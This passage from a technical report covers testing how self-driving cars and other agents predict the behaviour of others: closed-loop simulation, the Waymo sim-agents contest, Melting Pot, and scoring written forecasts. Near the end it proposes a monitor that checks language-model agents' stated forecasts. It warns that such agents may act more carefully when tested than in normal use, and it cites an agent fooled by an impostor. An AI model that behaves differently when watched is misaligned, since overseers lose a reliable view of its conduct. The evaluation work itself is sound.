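ADE on the recordings had no significant correlation with driving performance. With the sophisticated planner, programs with larger errors even tended to drive better, though with only eight programs this could be chance. ADE measured while the car was driving matched performance much more closely. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what they call the dynamics gap. A forecast changes the car's next move, which changes what other people do, but in a recording they do the same thing whatever the forecast. They calculate that this gap explains 77.0% of the mismatch between ADE and driving with the simple planner and 70.3% with the sophisticated one. Those figures imply correlations of about −0.77 and −0.51 between ADE measured during driving and performance, where −1 would mean a perfect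 match between small errors and good driving. The second is too weak to be conclusive with eight programs.

Forecasting speed also affected the scores. When the car had to plan 30 times a second in real time, a program that assumed everyone would keep a constant velocity scored 0.753, and a neural network called LaneGCN scored 0.637. The constant-velocity program takes 1 millisecond to make a forecast, while LaneGCN takes 24 milliseconds. With 30 times as much computing time, the gap almost closed, with scores of 0.761 and 0.742.

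A later study, *Measuring What Matters* (2025), again found only a weak relationship between ADE and driving performance. It points out that a forecast at an intersection should cover every plausible manoeuvre, whereas ADE compares the forecast with the one that happened.

### Simulated people who react

In a closed-loop test, the system acts and its counterparts respond, so someone has to build the counterparts. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, describe a public contest to do this. It works as follows:

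1. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded movement for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
2. They simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. Every tenth of a second, each road user has to take account of what the others have just done.
3. The program that drives the self-driving car must be separate from the one that controls everyone else, so that developers could later insert a new version of the car.
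4. Waymo checks how likely the real outcome was according to the 32 simulated ones, using measurements such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions.
5. A weighted average of these likelihoods gives a realism score between 0 and 1.

For example, if a real driver braked gently and the simulated driver does the same in 24 of the 32 runs, that measurement gets a likelihood of 0.75. Repeating a single guess 32 times is therefore risky. One of Waymo's models scored 11% better when its 32 runs differed from one another.

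The 2023 winner scored 0.645. Road users who kept their speed and direction scored 0.287, and replaying what really happened scored 0.722, the practical maximum. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the company has since changed the scoring, for instance by adding red-light violations in 2025. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable.

*AutoWorld* (2026) has the highest recent score, 0.7865, just ahead of a rival's 0.7857. A constant-velocity model scores 0.3985 on the 2025 leaderboard, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). Hand-written rules do much better than that but don't match the best learned models. SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version (*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, 2025). Waymo held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open (Waymo, *Challenges*).

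Simulated drivers with a high realism score can still be unsafe. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained to imitate 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than agents trained by self-play with a little human data, which scored 0.725.

The score also measures reactions to ordinary driving, because entrants control the self-driving car too, and Waymo judges that car by how closely it imitates the recorded one. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well simulated people respond to a car that does something strange, such as stopping halfway through a turn. Montali and colleagues suggest adding cars that entrants do not control.

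### The circularity objection

Simulated people behave as their designers built or trained them to. If engineers believe that bus drivers yield to a car ahead of them, they may build a simulator in which bus drivers always yield, and testing in it won't show that the belief is wrong. The Google car that hit a bus in 2016, after expecting it to yield, would have passed such a test.

Replaying recorded traffic avoids relying on the designers' opinions about how people drive. But Montali and colleagues note that replayed drivers seem far too aggressive, because they never leave their recorded path, while simulated drivers who follow standard rules are too accommodating. Replayed traffic therefore penalizes a car for counting on even the small adjustments that real drivers make, and accommodating traffic hides the faults of a car that pushes in.

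One response is to learn the simulated drivers' behaviour from recordings, as the Waymo contest encourages. But Waymo's data contain few examples of rare behaviour, and several entrants made their simulations look better by discarding simulated futures that contained collisions. Discarding these removes distracted drivers, who exist on real roads, and can also remove crashes that the self-driving car caused.

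Another approach is to test planners against many kinds of driver. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested planners in 1,000 crowded scenes with different traffic. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on comfort and lane keeping. One planner learned entirely by self-play. Another follows cautious rules and hands over to the first when those rules find no acceptable path.

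| Surrounding traffic | Self-play planner | Combined planner |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Aggressive drivers | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| Normal drivers | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| Rule-based drivers | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| Cautious drivers | 44.3 | 47.6 |
| Recorded drivers who do not react | 38.8 | 41.7 |

The self-play planner did best among copies of itself. Even after 100 billion training steps, it caused about ten times as many collisions with rule-based drivers as with copies. A company that tested it only with copies would have badly overestimated its safety.

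Varying the simulated drivers only partly answers the circularity objection, because the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers all come from one network whose settings the researchers chose. Tran and colleagues also accept that their simulator is only a substitute for real road users. The remaining remedy is to compare simulated drivers with real ones. If simulated drivers yield in 99% of merges and real drivers yield to the same car in 90%, the designers have found a wrong assumption before relying on it further.

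### Partners the agent has never met

Self-play agents often fail with separately trained partners, so researchers set some partners aside for testing, much as they set aside images to test an image classifier. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general test with more than 80 scenarios. Agents can train in the setting, such as a shared orchard, for any length of time. They meet the other agents in the test, called the background population, only when the test begins, and they cannot learn during it. The background population typically appears alongside familiar agents (*Melting Pot 2.0*, 2022).

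The researchers give the example of a carmaker that does not know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Some scenarios therefore put a few of the tested agents among many strangers, whose conventions they must learn. Others put a few strangers among many tested agents. A third type fills every place with copies of one agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

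Leibo and colleagues created the strangers by rewarding programs for particular habits. In one game, players have to clean a river or their berries stop growing, and one of the strangers cleans only if others do.

The tests revealed weaknesses that training scores had not shown. In two coordination games, some agents trained to maximize the whole group's reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximize their own individual reward, but with strangers they scored closer to random play. They had met only cooperative partners in training, so uncooperative strangers could exploit them.

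A low score with strangers can have causes other than wrong assumptions about them. In the cooking games, none of the agents learned to do better than chance even with familiar partners, so their scores with strangers are not evidence of what they expected. The researchers also trained an agent directly on each test scenario, and its score roughly indicates the best achievable. But Melting Pot measures only rewards, so even a large drop in score with strangers does not show what an agent expected its partners to do.

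### Forecasts written down in advance

The most direct way to detect wrong assumptions about other agents is to make each agent state its forecast before it acts. For companies that run several language-model agents, Reid and colleagues propose that every agent write one sentence before each action about what it expects each of the others to do. A separate monitor then compares these forecasts with what happens. The company repeats this over many simulated periods, with surges in demand and late deliveries based on its past purchases. It also tests each agent alone. An agent that reasons well alone but forecasts badly in the group probably has wrong assumptions about the others.

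In one example, an agent that manages stock wrongly expects that the pricing agent "may reduce prices to generate additional demand". A forecast with the word "may" is hard to prove wrong. If the agent has to add a probability, the monitor can score the forecast.

Two common scoring rules are the Brier score and log loss. In both, lower is better. Let f be the forecast probability that a driver yields, and let o be 1 if the driver yields and 0 if not:

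Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Log loss = average of −[o × ln f + (1 − o) × ln(1 − f)]

Suppose drivers yield 90% of the time. One system forecasts 0.90 and is well calibrated, while the other forecasts 0.99.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.90² = 0.090 | −0.9 ln 0.90 − 0.1 ln 0.10 = 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² = 0.098 | −0.9 ln 0.99 − 0.1 ln 0.01 = 0.47 |

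The overconfident forecast is only 9% worse by the Brier score but 44% worse by log loss. When a driver unexpectedly refuses, raising the forecast from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the Brier penalty, which cannot exceed 1, only from 0.81 to 0.98, but it doubles the log penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. Log loss is therefore the better choice when a rare refusal means a crash. However, a forecast of exactly 1 gets an infinite log penalty if it is wrong even once, so testers have to cap forecasts below 1.

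Testers can also use differences in log loss to estimate how much data a test needs. Here the calibrated forecast has a log loss about 0.144 lower per encounter, so after 21 encounters the evidence would on average favour it by 20 to 1. But if a system forecasts 0.995 and the true rate is 0.985, reaching 20 to 1 takes about 460 encounters. That error is still large enough to turn the merging car's expected gain into a loss. A rate measured over all drivers may also miss an error about one kind of driver, so testers would need that many encounters for each kind.

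Asking an agent for a forecast can change what it does. In the SimpleToM stories, language models predicted people's actions much better after a reminder of what those people knew. An agent that has to write forecasts may therefore be more careful in the test than in normal use, so testers should run some of the trials without asking for forecasts.

### A design with four cells

Testers can combine these methods with the substitution test, which reruns a failure with the true scene supplied. They run the system with its own perception and with the true scene, and in each case they run it with both typical agents and unusual ones, such as a driver who slows down to read house numbers. They should use recordings to determine what is typical, because the designers' idea of a typical driver may be the wrong assumption that caused the failure.

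The following results are invented. They give the number of failed merges per 1,000 for four imaginary cars.

| Car | Typical drivers, own perception | Typical drivers, true scene | Unusual drivers, own perception | Unusual drivers, true scene | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 66 | 8 | Perception |
| B | 12 | 4 | 70 | 52 | Expectations about unusual drivers |
| C | 10 | 5 | 64 | 9 | Perception of unusual drivers |
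| D | 55 | 50 | 61 | 54 | Planning, or expectations about all drivers |

Car B fails 70 times with unusual drivers. Supplying the true scene prevents 18 of these failures, which suggests that perception errors caused them. About 4 of the remaining 52 would likely occur with typical drivers too, so the other 48 come from the drivers' unusual behaviour. If each condition uses a separate set of 1,000 merges, the 95% margin of error is about 21 for the first difference and 14 for the second. The effect of the wrong expectation is therefore clear, but the apparent effect of perception could be due to chance. Running the same merges under each condition and comparing them one by one would narrow the margins.

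Car C has trouble seeing people correctly when they do something unexpected. Uber's car in Tempe may have had this problem, since its software never labelled a woman as a pedestrian while she was crossing away from a crosswalk.

Car D's fault could lie in its expectations of other drivers or in its planner, and written forecasts help show which. If its forecasts are poor when it has the true scene, its expectations are wrong, and if they are good, the planner is more likely at fault. The Google car's mistake would have shown up even with typical drivers and the true scene, because a bus driver who keeps going past a car at the kerb is behaving normally.

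Each unusual driver should also differ from typical ones in only one respect. A towed pickup that rolls at an angle would produce the same pattern as car B, although the error is about how a vehicle moves, not what anyone intends. Separate trials with an unusual goal, a false belief or slow reactions would narrow down which assumption is wrong.

### Correct forecasts that a planner does not use

The four cells cannot show whether a better forecast would have prevented a failure, because a planner may use the forecast poorly. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving planners the true future movements of nearby road users. The table shows scores out of 100 for two planners, DTPP and DIPP, in simulations where other vehicles react. The Val14 benchmark is mostly routine driving, and the interPlan benchmark contains 80 difficult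 scenes.

| Planner and test | Own forecasts | Perfect forecasts | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP, Val14 | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 |
| DIPP, Val14 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 |
| DTPP, interPlan | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| DIPP, interPlan | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

Removing the forecasts made every score worse, so the planners did use them. But perfect forecasts barely improved scores in routine driving and lowered them in difficult scenes. In one scene, DTPP avoided a crossing pedestrian using its own inaccurate forecast but collided when given a perfect one. The planners may have adapted to flaws in the forecasts they trained with. DTPP did have fewer collisions on interPlan with perfect forecasts, though the overall score doesn't show this.

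The researchers suspect that planners are limited mainly by the set of moves they consider. In a scene that required several lane changes, none of the learned planners they show considered any. When the researchers gave a simple rule-based planner more varied moves to choose from, its interPlan score rose from 41.9 to 63.7. If a planner never considers the right move, giving it the true scene or the true forecast may not fix any of its failures.

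Some driving models have no separate forecast to replace. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used simple classifiers to read the forecast of where another vehicle would go, and the plan for the model's own vehicle, from inside three such models. When they altered the forecast, the plan changed in 36 of 59 scenes for one model, 37 of 58 for the second and 40 of 64 for the third, or about 62% overall. The plan therefore often depends on the forecast, but correcting the forecast will not always correct the plan. In two of the models, signs of the dangerous vehicle became strong only in the last second before a collision, which is usually too late to avoid it.

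### What developers and regulators test in 2026

Vehicle regulators mainly examine what a vehicle does. A car that wrongly predicts what another road user will do can still pass the EU's test encounters if it brakes in time. Under the UN's new global rules, manufacturers could include scores for the accuracy of a vehicle's predictions in their safety cases, but the draft guidance lets them choose the method.

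Developers rely heavily on closed-loop simulation, which Waymo calls a key ingredient in developing self-driving cars. Companies may also measure how well their cars predict other road users' behavior on real roads, but they rarely publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether a low crash rate comes from accurate predictions or from good braking.

Testing of language-model agents is less settled. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues found no established standards for governing groups of such agents. They recommend starting with simulations and gradually moving to tests where failures could do more harm, while studying the agents' messages and trying to make the agents fail. The trials of 2025 and 2026 mostly measured outcomes, such as a shop's profit, though several used deliberately difficult counterparts.

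Few of those trials reran a failure after giving the agent the correct information, although this is much easier with text than with traffic. Testers could repeat the conversation in which an agent mistook an impostor for its owner and add one line stating who was really writing. They could also ask the agent beforehand how likely the request is to be genuine.
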